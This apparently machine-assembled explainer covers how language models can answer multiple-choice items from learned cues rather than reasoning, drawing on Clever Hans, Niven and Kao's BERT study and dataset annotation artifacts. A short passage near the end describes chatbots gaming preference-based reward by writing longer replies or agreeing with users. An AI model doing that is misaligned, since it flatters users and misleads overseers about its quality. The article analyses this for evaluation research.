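# Learned cues versus reasoning in AI answer choices

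## What it means to answer from a cue, and why accuracy cannot show it

Researchers often use multiple-choice tests to judge the abilities of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model that picks the right option may have worked from the question, or it may have learned in training that right answers tend to come with some other feature, such as a particular word or tag, and picked the option that had it. Both methods lead to the same option on most items, so a high score doesn't show which one the model used.

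A cue is a feature of the input that points to one answer option without bearing on whether that option is right. The content is the part of the input that determines which answer is right. Sometimes a cue correlates with the right answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to what the question asks, which statisticians call a spurious correlation.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and it picks an option by giving that option's letter or wording a higher probability than the other's. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, often questions with their right answers, to make similar outputs more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a program or a person scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable.

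Even reading off a model's choice takes some care. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two methods. A researcher can ask the model to reply "1" or "2", or compare the probabilities it gives to the two options written out, such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". In a 2024 experiment the paper discusses, Hu and Frank found that the methods give different results and that comparing probabilities often gives better ones.

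### The claim

In the strict sense, a model answers from a cue when its choice depends on a feature that it learned to link with an option, and would stay the same if the content changed. Suppose the right option in the training data nearly always ended in a full stop. A test asks which city lies further north, "Oslo." or "Rome", and the model picks Oslo. If it still picks Oslo when we change "north" to "south" and leave the options alone, and it switches to Rome when we move the full stop there, then its choice depends on the full stop, not the question.

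A model reasons, in the operational sense used here, when its choice follows the content as the content changes. This definition implies nothing about consciousness or understanding. The changes must include items the model has not seen before, as an example from Millière and Rathkopf shows. A giant lookup table of memorised sums would give the right total for every sum in it but fail on any other. By the same argument, a network that had learned a general method of addition would count as competent even if no human adds that way.

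*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which concerns psychological tests given to language models, sets a stricter standard than this. It requires that a model produce its answer by the process that the interpretation of its score assumes. It calls the failure to do so "mechanistic substitution", as when output fits moral reasoning but something else produced it. This standard is reasonable if the aim is to credit a model with a human trait, but the weaker definition is enough for deciding whether a model used the question or a cue. An experimenter can test the weaker definition by editing items.

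### Clever Hans

The standard illustration of answering from a cue is a horse named Hans. His owner, a mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, spent four years teaching him arithmetic with wooden pins, a counting frame, and rewards of bread and carrots. Hans answered by tapping a hoof, and by 1904 he appeared to add, read, spell and work out calendar dates. That September, thirteen men, including a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo, examined Hans over two days. Different members watched von Osten's head, eyes and hands, and they found no signals.

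Oskar Pfungst, who worked with the psychologist Carl Stumpf, began his own tests that autumn and published them in 1907. His main method, as *Clever Hans* explains, was to vary whether the questioner knew the answer. When Hans had to tap a number shown on a card, he was right in 98% of 42 tests if the questioner could see the card and in 8% of 49 if nobody could. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, but 29 of 31 when Pfungst immediately repeated each sum with the total known. Large blinders had the same effect. Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not.

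The cue was a movement of the questioner's head. The questioner bent forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the answer, the questioner's head jerked up, often imperceptibly, and Hans stopped. Pfungst could stop Hans even with his back to the horse, which counts against later accounts that say Hans read faces, such as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024). In the most telling test, Pfungst set the cue against the correct answer. He asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six such tests gave similar results.

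Hans's right answers misled so many careful people partly because they were looking for a trick, and there was none. Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was absent, which seemed to rule out a private code, but the strangers made the same involuntary head movement. Von Osten had a better argument, that Hans must understand numbers because he solved problems he had never practised. But the head movement worked for any problem whose answer the questioner knew. Stumpf regretted that nobody had thought to ask for the cube root of 729, which Hans could not have learned. Even the horse's errors looked like thought, because a slightly late signal made him hesitate or overshoot by one, as a person does when miscounting.

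The September commission had tried a few problems whose answers the questioner did not know. Hans did badly on them, and the commission suggested in its record that a misunderstanding about the instructions may have been the reason.

Nobody had taught Hans the cue. Stumpf concluded in December 1904 that the horse had learned over the years to watch his master's posture because doing so earned him carrots and bread. Pfungst called the habit "an unintentional by-product of an unsuccessful attempt at real education". This is close to reinforcement learning. A trainer rewards right answers, but another signal accompanies every right answer, so the learner can earn the reward by using that signal alone.

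*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an image classifier, reported by Lapuschkin and colleagues in 2019, that identified horses almost perfectly because many of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological testing applied to language models, cites a similar 2025 finding by Beger and colleagues on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer an abstract rule from examples. Models with top scores often relied on surface rules that missed the intended abstraction.

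### A hundred items

Suppose a test has 100 two-option items, and a cue points to the right option on 90 of them (agreeing items) and the wrong option on the other 10 (conflict items). A policy that always picks the cued option scores 90. A policy that ignores the cue and answers from the content, with 90% accuracy on both kinds of item, also scores 90. But on the conflict items, the first policy gets 0 of 10 right and the second gets 9.

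Real models often use both the cue and the content, so the table adds two mixed policies. One answers from the cue on a random half of the items and from the content on the rest. The other answers from the content on the 80% of items where it can work out the answer, and from the cue on the rest. The half points appear because the figures are averages.

| Policy | Right, of 90 agreeing | Right, of 10 conflict | Total |
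|---|---|---|---|
| Cue only | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Content only, 90% accurate | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Cue on half the items, content on half | 85.5 | 4.5 | 90 |
| Content where known (80%), cue otherwise | 90 | 8 | 98 |

The third row illustrates a general result. Let *w* be the share of items, chosen at random, on which the cue decides the answer. Accuracy is then *w* + 0.9(1 − *w*) on agreeing items and 0.9(1 − *w*) on conflict items. Weighted 90 to 10, these average 90% whatever the value of *w*, so total accuracy in this test cannot show how much the model uses the cue. Subtracting accuracy on conflict items from accuracy on agreeing items does give *w*. Here, 95% minus 45% is 50%, the share of items the cue decided.

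The tie-breaking policy in the last row is more worrying in practice. If it guessed on the 20 items it could not solve, it would get about 10 right and score about 90. Using the cue raises its score to 98. Anyone who ranks models by total score will therefore prefer the model that uses the cue. Training that rewards right answers also favors using the cue, although other factors affect which feature a model learns.

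Ten conflict items are enough to distinguish a policy that gets none right from one that gets nine right, but the half-and-half policy would get seven or more right about one time in ten, and could then be mistaken for a decent content policy. Conflict items may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the cue. A cleaner comparison uses the same item with and without the cue, as Pfungst did when he repeated each sum. If the model switches to the cued option when the cue is added and nothing else changes, the cue caused the switch, which is cue-following in the strict sense.

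### Where the cue sits

The cue may be in the answer options of a dataset, for instance if the people who wrote the items tended to make the right option longer. A model trained on such items can learn to favor longer options, and an auditor can find the pattern by counting how often the right option is the longest. A cue may also be in the prompt, as when a user adds that a professor thinks the answer is B. A model can follow that hint without having seen it in training, and doing so may be rational if professors are usually right. A third kind of cue is a marker that accompanied one answer throughout training, like the copyright tag on the horse pictures or the movement of von Osten's head. This kind depends entirely on the training history, so the best evidence comes from experimenters who plant the marker themselves.

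If the marker always accompanies the right answer in training, the training set is confounded. Content and cue predict the same answer, so success cannot show which one the model learned. Animal researchers face the same problem in the Aesop's fable task, in which the subject drops objects into a tube of water to raise a floating reward. *Exploring the relative contributions of reward-history and functionality information to children's acquisition* points out that the objects that work are also the ones that have brought rewards. A subject may therefore choose them merely because it likes them. Some researchers count only the first trial, before any reward, but a subject may still carry over habits from similar situations, and one that fails the first trial might have learned the physics given a few more. Carried-over habits are a greater concern with a language model, whose earlier training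 data include a large part of the internet.

### The dispute over association

Psychologists have long argued about what to assume when such evidence is missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* describes association, in its basic sense, as the linking of pairs of thoughts through past experience. In 1894 Conwy Lloyd Morgan set the rule that nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would account for it. Buckner (2011), in *Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and 'Mere Association'*, describes how this rule, known as Morgan's canon, made association the field's null hypothesis, which experimenters must rule out before claiming anything more sophisticated. *The hidden side of animal cognition research* reports a survey in which over 70% of researchers agreed that the canon is important, though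 many of those who added comments warned against applying it blindly.

The canon is usually defended on the grounds that associative explanations are simpler, but Buckner thinks this fails because hardly anyone specifies the measure of simplicity. He offers a better defence, which is that basic conditioning turns up nearly everywhere, in sea slugs, fruit flies and even rat spinal cords cut off from the brain, so it is always a possibility to take seriously. He adds, following the philosopher Elliott Sober, that if the higher mechanism can do everything the lower one can and more, then not seeing the extra ability in conditions that should bring it out counts against the higher mechanism. Conflict items provide such conditions. *What can associative learning do for planning?* goes further than Buckner on the associative side, citing the complex behaviour that associative learning models produce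 in AI research as a reason to think that apes and crows might also plan by association.

The opposing side raises several objections. Mikhalevich, Powell and Logan (2017) argue in *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* that the same flexible behaviour often fits several mechanisms equally well, and that a blanket preference for the simpler one does not settle which is at work. Morgan himself allowed the higher explanation where independent evidence supported it, in a 1903 passage quoted in *Why the study of comparative psychology is important to neuroscientists*. And *Associative learning as higher-order cognition* (2018) denies that associative learning and higher-order cognition exclude each other. This last objection matters most for language models, because a network that learns from statistical regularities is, in one sense, associative by construction. If that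 ruled out reasoning, there would be nothing left to test. The operational definition avoids this problem by counting a learned link between the content and the right answer as reasoning if it holds up on new items, even if it was learned by association.

Comparisons between AI and people can also be unfair. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, uses the word "anthropofabulation", from his 2013 paper, for the habit of scoring other minds against an inflated picture of the human one. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, count among AI's Clever Hans moments the failures of image classifiers on pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice. Buckner argues that suitably altered pictures may fool people too, though he grants that the evidence is controversial. A similar argument applies to multiple-choice tests. A student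 who picks the longest option when stumped is using a cue to break a tie, but few examiners would conclude that the student cannot reason.

Voudouris and colleagues also warn about the opposite error. Early studies concluded that dogs cannot keep track of a hidden object, but the dogs were following the distracting container in which the experimenter had moved it. A low score on conflict items can mislead in a similar way, because it shows which policy the model used but not whether the model could have answered from the content. To find that out, the experimenter has to remove the cue. Hans's accuracy fell to 8% without his cue. A language model that follows a wrong hint on every conflict item may still get 90% right once the hint is gone, in which case the model, unlike Hans, can answer without the hint but follows it when it is present.

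## A worked case: choosing between two premises by the word "not"

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, trained a language model to choose between two premises. Its best score came within three points of the average for untrained people, but they found that the model could get most of the way to that score without being given the argument the premises belonged to.

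The model was BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT cannot hold a conversation. Google trained it on books and Wikipedia, mainly to fill in missing words, and other researchers then fine-tuned it for their own tasks.

### The task

Most arguments leave something out. "It is raining, so you should take an umbrella" relies on the unstated premise that it is bad to get wet. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called a premise of this kind a warrant. In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, which Ivan Habernal and colleagues published in 2018, each item has a claim, a reason for the claim, and two candidate premises. One premise makes the reason support the claim. The other makes the same reason support the opposite claim. The solver has to pick the first. One of Niven and Kao's examples runs roughly as follows:

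- Claim: Google is not a harmful monopoly.
- Reason: People are free to use something else.
- Right premise: Other search engines don't redirect to Google.
- Wrong premise: Every other search engine redirects to Google.

If every other search engine leads back to Google, people can't really avoid it, and the reason no longer supports the claim. To see this, a solver has to know that Google is a search engine and that a monopoly depends on customers having nowhere else to go. (Benjamin Heinzerling, in The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*, also points out that the example uses "redirect" oddly, to mean something like using search results that Google provides.)

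Habernal and colleagues ran a competition on this task, and *SemEval-2018 Task 12* (2018) describes the 1,970 items and the 21 systems that took part. The best system got 71.2% right, and many did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Niven and Kao fine-tuned the larger version of BERT on 1,210 of the items. BERT scored each premise separately, reading it together with the claim and reason, and the premise with the higher score became its answer. They repeated the training 20 times from different random starting points. The best run got 77.0% of the test items right, against an average of 79.8% for untrained people and 90.9% for people with training.

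The comparison favors BERT, because it sets the best of 20 runs against an average person. BERT's median was 71.2%, about the same as the competition winner's score. In five of the runs it failed to learn even the training items properly, a known problem when researchers fine-tune BERT on small datasets. Still, 71% was surprising, because nobody had given the model the background knowledge the task seemed to need.

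### Counting a word

Niven and Kao looked at the items that BERT got right most reliably and noticed that it seemed to use particular words in the premises, especially "not". To measure how much help a word could give, they defined three quantities. For a word *k* in a dataset of *n* items:

- Applicability, *α*, is the number of items in which *k* appears in one premise but not in the other.
- Productivity, *π*, is the number of those items in which the premise containing *k* is the right one, divided by *α*.
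- Coverage, *ξ*, is *α* / *n*, the share of all items in which *k* distinguishes the premises.

With two options, a word is a useful cue if its productivity is above 0.5. Over the whole dataset, "not" has a productivity of 0.61 and a coverage of 0.64. The cue picks the right premise in the Google item, since that premise has "don't" and the wrong one has no negation.

A solver that uses only the word "not" would pick the premise containing it whenever only one premise does, and guess on the remaining items. From these figures, its expected accuracy is *ξπ* + (1 − *ξ*) × 0.5, which for the whole dataset is 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 57%. The last column of the table applies the same formula to each part of the data.

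| Part of the dataset | Productivity of "not" | Coverage of "not" | Expected score of the "not" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.65 | 0.66 | 59.9% |
| Validation | 0.62 | 0.44 | 55.3% |
| Test | 0.52 | 0.77 | 51.5% |
| All | 0.61 | 0.64 | 57.0% |

The word "not" is a fairly good guide to the answer in the training items, but in the test items a solver that relied on it would beat guessing by only a point and a half. It therefore can't explain a test score of 71% or 77%, even though it has become the study's best-known detail.

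If BERT got its score from cues, it must have used cues other than "not". Niven and Kao found weaker ones in common words such as "is", "do" and "are", and strong ones in pairs such as "will not" and "cannot". They counted only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, so they may have missed more complicated patterns. BERT also seems to have used "not" selectively. Niven and Kao trained two simpler models for comparison and looked at the items each model found easy. The share of these items that depended on "not" was smaller for BERT than for the simpler models. They take this as a sign that BERT had learned when to ignore "not" and use something else.

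### Hiding the argument

A list of cues shows what a model could have used. To find out how well BERT could score using cues alone, Niven and Kao retrained it with parts of each item removed. If BERT sees only the two premises, it has no argument to fit them to, so any score above 50% has to come from the wording of the premises. Researchers had already run similar partial-input tests on other language datasets.

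BERT's best run got 71.2% of the test items right when given only the premises. The table gives its results on the original test set and on the mirrored test set described below.

| What BERT saw | Original, median | Original, best run | Mirrored, median | Mirrored, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and premises | 71.2% | 77.0% | 50.5% | 53.3% |
| Premises only | 67.5% | 71.2% | 50.1% | 50.2% |
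| Reason and premises | 57.4% | 75.0% | 50.0% | 50.2% |
| Claim and premises | 50.3% | 73.2% | 50.0% | 51.8% |

Niven and Kao then accounted for the whole 77% by adding three figures. The premises alone give a best score of 71.2%. Adding the reason raises it by 3.8 points, and adding the claim instead raises it by 2.0. They attribute both gains to cues because neither combination is a complete argument.

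The reasoning behind this neat sum is weak because the four best scores come from four separately trained sets of models, and gains from different models need not add up. If we use medians instead of best scores, adding the reason lowers the score by 10.1 points and adding the claim lowers it by 17.2. The same sum then predicts 40.2% for a model whose actual median was 71.2%. The low medians probably reflect runs in which training failed.

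The best score also depends a good deal on luck. Niven and Kao later fixed a fault in how their code set its random starting points and reran some of the experiments. The smaller BERT's best score rose 4 points, from 68.5% to 72.5%, which is as large as the gain they had credited to the reason.

Despite these objections, the premises-only result still shows that the wording of the premises was enough to score about 71%. But a model that saw the whole item could have reached a similar score in another way, and the partial-input test can't rule that out.

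### Why mirrored pairs give exactly 50%

The design of the task allowed a better test. The wrong premise makes the reason support the opposite claim, so negating the claim makes that premise right. The mirrored version of the Google item has the claim "Google is a harmful monopoly" with the same reason and premises, and the right answer is now that all other search engines redirect to Google. Niven and Kao made such a copy of every test item and combined the copies with the originals. For most copies, the opposite claim already existed in the dataset, and a native English speaker wrote the rest.

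A policy that uses only the premises has the same input in both versions of an item, so it picks the same premise both times. That premise is right in one version and wrong in the other, so the policy gets exactly half the items right, whatever words it uses and however it combines them. A policy that guesses also averages 50%, because if it picks a given premise with probability *p*, its chance of being right is *p* on one version and 1 − *p* on the other. In Niven and Kao's terms, every word in the premises now has a productivity of exactly 0.5.

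The argument also covers a policy that uses the reason, since the reason stays the same. Only the claim changes, so a model can score above 50% only if the claim affects its choice. BERT could not have used the order of the premises to find the answer, because it scored each premise separately.

After retraining, BERT had a median score of 50.5% on this test and a best score of 53.3%. Its best score in the later rerun was 53.9%. These scores suggest that BERT answered few, if any, items from the content. A model that answered a tenth of the items from the content with 90% accuracy, and the rest from the premises with 50% accuracy, would average 54%.

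Mirrored pairs don't remove every cue, however. A model can get both versions of the Google item right with a rule that requires no knowledge of monopolies or search engines: if the claim contains "not", pick the premise with "not", and otherwise pick the premise without it. A score above 50% shows that the claim affected the model's answers, but the model may have matched words in the claim with words in the premises.

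### What BERT trained on before the mirrored test

Niven and Kao wrote in the paper that they had trained BERT on mirrored items before giving it the mirrored test, but they corrected this in an erratum published with their code. They had trained it on the original items, without negated claims, plus copies in which they had swapped the two premises. Training on negated claims would have removed the cues in the premises, but it still left a way to score above chance. They attributed this to further cues in the combination of claim and premise, and promised details in a later paper.

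The erratum doesn't specify which premise counts as right in a swapped copy, and this affects how to interpret the scores. If the right answer moved with its premise, each copy was the same item in a different order, and the word cues stayed in the training data. If the right answer kept its old position, the training data contained every question twice with opposite answers, and no model could have learned from it which premise to prefer. Only this second arrangement would break cues that combine claim and premise, which is the purpose Niven and Kao give for the swap. But then any model would be expected to score near 50%, including one capable of learning to follow arguments.

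Another of their experiments avoids this problem. It tested models trained on the ordinary data, as in the 77% result, on the mirrored set. All of them scored below 50%. Niven and Kao give no exact figures, and the scores may cover either the negated copies alone or the copies together with the originals. In both cases, models that did better than chance on the originals must have got most of the copies wrong. When the claim changed to its opposite, they usually stayed with the premise they would have picked before, which fits the definition of answering from a cue.

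Heinzerling objects to Niven and Kao calling their mirrored test set "adversarial", because the word usually refers to items that mislead a model into a wrong answer. But the negated copies do seem to have misled the models trained on ordinary data.

### Did BERT learn nothing about arguments?

Niven and Kao conclude that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension." Heinzerling agrees that cues can explain all of BERT's performance. He recommends the equivalent of Morgan's canon for neural networks, which is to assume that a successful model has learned nothing useful until someone proves otherwise.

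Their evidence supports only the conclusion that BERT's choices on this dataset depended mostly on the wording of the premises and hardly at all on whether the claim was affirmed or denied. That is enough to discard the 77% as a measure of reasoning, but it doesn't show what BERT could have learned from better data. There were only 1,210 ordinary training items, and they rewarded attention to words like "not".

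Habernal and colleagues had a similar difficulty in 2018 when they trained simpler models on items with negated claims. The models' accuracy was at chance, and the researchers suggested that the paired items might be too similar for those models to tell apart. A model can score 50% on mirrored pairs either because it ignores the claim or because it failed to learn the task at all.

### Later models

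A few months after Niven and Kao's paper, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues tested nine models on the mirrored items without training them on the task (*Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, November 2019). They wrote out each argument twice, once with each premise, and counted as the model's answer whichever version it gave the higher average probability per word. Without training on the task, the models could not have learned the dataset's word patterns from its training items.

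BERT-large scored 51.7% on the mirrored set, XLNet-large 57.0%, and RoBERTa-large, which has the same design as BERT but was trained on far more text, 59.9%. By the argument above, RoBERTa's score means that the claim had some influence on its choices. A model would get about the same score by answering a quarter of the items from the content with 90% accuracy and guessing the rest. All nine models did better on the mirrored set than on the original one, whereas fine-tuned BERT did worse on it. This fits the view that BERT's high score on the original items came from patterns it picked up in fine-tuning.

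Zhou and colleagues also edited items from this task and two others so that the right answer should switch, then counted how often a model got both versions right or both wrong. A model that always gives the same answer to both versions scores 0%, while guessing scores 50%. RoBERTa-large scored 29% when the edit added words, 33% when it deleted them and 44% when it replaced them, so it gave the same answer to both versions more often than guessing would.

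Newer models do far better on the original items. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, April 2026) reports results for several open models, again without training on the task. It uses F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is close to accuracy when there are two equally common answers. With four solved examples in the prompt, Llama-3.3-70b scored 0.908 and Qwen3-32b 0.876. Without examples, they scored 0.865 and 0.850.

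When the prompt told the models to think step by step, their scores fell to 0.549 and 0.673, but the drop is weak evidence about their reasoning. Qwen often reached its output limit before answering, and Ajjour and colleagues then assigned it a random answer. Llama often broke the required answer format.

A score of 0.908 is about the same as that of trained people, and nearly 20 points above BERT's best score from the premises alone. Four examples are also too few to teach a model that "not" slightly favors one premise, so these models probably use the claim and the reason. But ArgBench includes only the original items, which have been public since 2018, and some of them may have been in the models' training text along with the answers. Testing the models on newly negated claims would help to show whether they use the claim and reason or have memorised the answers. A model that had only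 memorised which premise was right would pick the same one after the claim was negated, and so score 50% on the pairs.

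## How cues that predict the answer get into training data

Most cues get into a dataset by accident, through the way people wrote the items, collected them or chose the correct answers. In the dataset that Niven and Kao studied, for example, the word "not" was an unintended hint.

### Habits of hired writers

The best-studied case is natural language inference. The solver reads one sentence, the premise, and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from it (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, researchers showed online workers a photo caption and asked them to write one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. A later dataset, MultiNLI, added premises from fiction, letters and telephone calls.

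In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. It got 67.0% of the SNLI test items right, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI, the figures were 53.9% and 35.4%.

The workers seem to have found quick ways to write each kind of sentence. One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed sentence was that at least three people were on the dock, the neutral one that she was selling the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradiction that she was not taking money for any of them. Across the dataset, vague words such as "animal" and "outdoors" are associated with entailment, reasons and purposes with neutral, and negation with contradiction. "Sleeping" is also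 associated with contradiction, since a sleeping person can't be doing whatever the caption describes, and so is "cat", probably because many of the photos showed dogs.

The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their sample caption described two dogs running through a field. The sample entailment answer called the dogs "animals outdoors", and the sample neutral answer had puppies running "to catch a stick".

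Hypothesis length was also a cue. About half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments. Some workers apparently made entailments by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

The classifier must have combined many cues to reach 67%, because even the five words most typical of contradictions in SNLI each appear in at most 3.2% of them. Some of these cues have few exceptions. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that only 1,521 (0.7%) of the 206,175 items in a MultiNLI training set were entailments containing "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". A model that learned to rule out entailment whenever it saw one of these words would rarely be wrong in training.

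If the workers' habits caused these cues, items made another way should lack them. *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018) describes inference items converted from questions and answers about films. In these items, negation did not predict that a hypothesis failed to follow from its premise, and length had little or no relation to the label. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation is associated with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in more natural text.

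A wider comparison supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a model on only the hypotheses from each of ten datasets. On six, the model beat always guessing the most common label. It gained the most on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets for which people had written hypotheses on request. For five other datasets, people had only labelled existing pairs of sentences, and on three of those the model did no better than guessing the most common label.

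### When one person writes both options

The Story Cloze task asks the solver to choose between two endings for a four-sentence story. Its designers, who took more care than most, had the same worker write both endings for each story so that differences between writers could not give the answer away. Other workers checked the results, and nine simple methods all scored at about chance.

*The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (Schwartz, Sap and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that picked the right ending to a story 72.4% of the time without using the story. It used only the length of each ending, short sequences of words or parts of speech, and runs of four characters. The best published system, which could use the stories, scored 2.3 points higher. Right endings had more pronouns and exclamation marks, while wrong ones had more negative words such as "hates".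 Their average lengths differed by less than a third of a word. Having the same person write both endings removes differences in personal style, but people also write differently when asked to write something wrong.

COPA, a dataset about common sense, gives a premise, such as "The man broke his toe", and asks which of two options was its cause or its result. In *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019), Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the options alone, and it scored 59.6%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They also measured the productivity of individual words, as Niven and Kao had done. When only one option contained "a", that option was right 57.5% of the time. For "the", the figure was 38.8%, so an option that alone contained "the" was more likely to be wrong.

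In Commonsense Explanation (Cs-Ex), the solver reads a false statement such as "He drinks apple" and picks the best of three reasons why it makes no sense. *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons* (Kavumba, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2021) found that two sizes of RoBERTa scored 82.1% and 85.4% when given only the reasons, without the false statement. Guessing would score 33.3%. The most useful single word was again "not", since a good explanation of why something is nonsense often says what cannot happen, as in "Apple can not be drunk".

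### Flaws that exam writers know about

Teachers have long known that students can guess the answer when the options are badly written. A student might pick the option that is longest, repeats a word from the question, or is the only one that fits the question grammatically. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to judge 12 multiple-choice benchmarks against a 19-rule checklist from education research.

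BenchMarker has a separate check for shortcuts, meaning cues in the options that let a model answer without the question. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each see only the options, pick one and guess the question. The toolkit flags an item if they pick the right option but guess the wrong question. For example, if the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, a model might take a shortcut and pick the can because it is the only drink. Or it might work out that the question is about recycling, and so answer something close to the real question. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the share of suspect items fell from 83% to 6% once Balepur and colleagues removed those whose question the models had guessed.

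The audit covered up to 1,000 items from each benchmark. It found shortcuts in 12% of items in MMLU, which has exam questions in many subjects, and in 23% of SocialIQA, which is about everyday social situations. It found them in 31% of HellaSwag, which asks how a scene continues. Every HellaSwag item also broke at least two of the 19 rules. Benchmarks taken from real student exams broke fewer rules.

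These rates are rough. In a check on 271 items, GPT-5 agreed with human annotators about shortcuts 82% of the time, while a judge that never reported a shortcut would have agreed 64% of the time. Also, many of the 19 rules concern clarity rather than cues. Even the rule on length is only indirect evidence, because it doesn't test whether the longest option is the right one. Under that rule, the options differed noticeably in length in 52% of HellaSwag items.

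### Uneven answer keys

A solver can do well without reading anything if one answer is right much more often than the others. In one dataset that Poliak and colleagues tested, the task is to decide whether a sentence still follows after someone adds or removes an adjective. One of the two possible labels is right for 85.3% of the test items, and their model got that score by learning to give that label every time. The best published system, which could read both sentences, scored 92.2%.

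In a multiple-choice test, the position of an option becomes a cue when the right answer appears there too often. If B is right on 40 of 100 four-option items, always choosing B scores 40% instead of the 25% expected by chance. This is one of the easiest cues to remove, since a program can shuffle the options. Researchers also plant such cues on purpose, for example by making A the right answer throughout.

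An answer key that favors one option can influence a model even without further training. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which the prompt includes a few solved examples. Models tend to repeat the answer that appears most often in these examples, or the one nearest the end of the prompt. They may also favor the first or last option regardless of the examples. A model that often chooses A may therefore not have been trained on data in which A was usually right.

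### Wrong options written by a machine

Writing plausible wrong answers is tedious, so dataset builders often generate them with a program. If people wrote the right answers, any difference between machine and human text becomes a cue to which answer is right.

Bad grammar was probably the cue in another dataset that Poliak and colleagues tested. A program made each hypothesis by replacing a word in the premise. For hypotheses that were not supposed to follow from the premise, it used replacements that human judges had rejected as paraphrases, which produced sentences such as "That is the way the system creations". The researchers checked samples of the model's answers by hand. Among the hypotheses it had labelled correctly, 88% of the 50 that followed were grammatical, compared with only 20% of the 50 that did not.

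Language models write much better sentences than that program did, but they make other mistakes. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with wrong options written by a language model. According to the audit by Balepur and colleagues, the share of items with implausible wrong options rose from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro, and the share with more than one right answer rose from 10% to 22%. For example, one item asks how an element's atomic number changes, and the answer is "zero", but the language model added "does not change" as a wrong option.

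An implausible option helps a guesser by leaving fewer options to consider. But BenchMarker's shortcut rate was 12% for both versions, so the new options do not seem to have made the right answer easier to find without the question. HellaSwag, whose wrong endings also came from a language model, has a much higher rate, but it is a different kind of test, so the comparison does not show that the machine-written endings are responsible.

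### Right and wrong answers from different sources

The same problem arises whenever all the examples of one class come from one source. The Story Cloze data allow an unusually clean measurement of it because they contain correct endings from two sources. Some came from the person who wrote the whole story, and others from workers who read the first four sentences and added a fifth. Schwartz and colleagues' classifier told the two kinds apart 68.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

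The cue to the right answer was also stronger when the right endings came from the original stories. Given one ending at a time, the classifier separated right from wrong with 75.6% accuracy in that case, compared with 64.5% when the same workers had written both. Dataset builders who save money by reusing existing text as the right answers and paying only for wrong ones will probably make the cue stronger.

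Such cues also appear in data other than text. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) cites work on detecting fake voice recordings, where genuine and fake recordings may contain different patterns of silence. *When More is Less* (2023) studies medical datasets that combine patients from different hospitals. If a disease is more common at one hospital, a model can use signs of which hospital a patient came from to predict the disease. Giving each hospital the same proportion of patients with the disease often helped, but not always.

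### Preference data

Chatbots also learn from comparisons, in which raters see two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. Each comparison is in effect a two-option question, with the rater's choice as the answer key. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices, and then use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

If raters tend to choose the longer reply, or the one that agrees with the user, then length and agreement predict which reply is labeled better. Even a weak tendency is enough. Suppose raters judge 80% of pairs on quality and pick the longer reply in the rest. If length is unrelated to quality, the longer reply wins half of the first group (40% of all pairs) and all of the second (20%), for a total of 60%. A reward model that used only length would match the raters' choice in 60% of comparisons.

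A cue in preference data can do more damage than one in a test because the model can produce the cue itself. A chatbot can earn a higher reward by writing longer replies or agreeing with users more often, while a model taking a test can't make the right option longer.

Cues are also harder to define here. A longer reply may be better because it contains more useful information, and agreeing with the user is correct when the user is right. So if raters prefer longer replies more often, that does not prove they made mistakes. A better test would compare replies of different lengths that contain the same information, or check whether raters still prefer the reply that agrees with the user when the user states a false belief.

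### Should any single word predict the answer?

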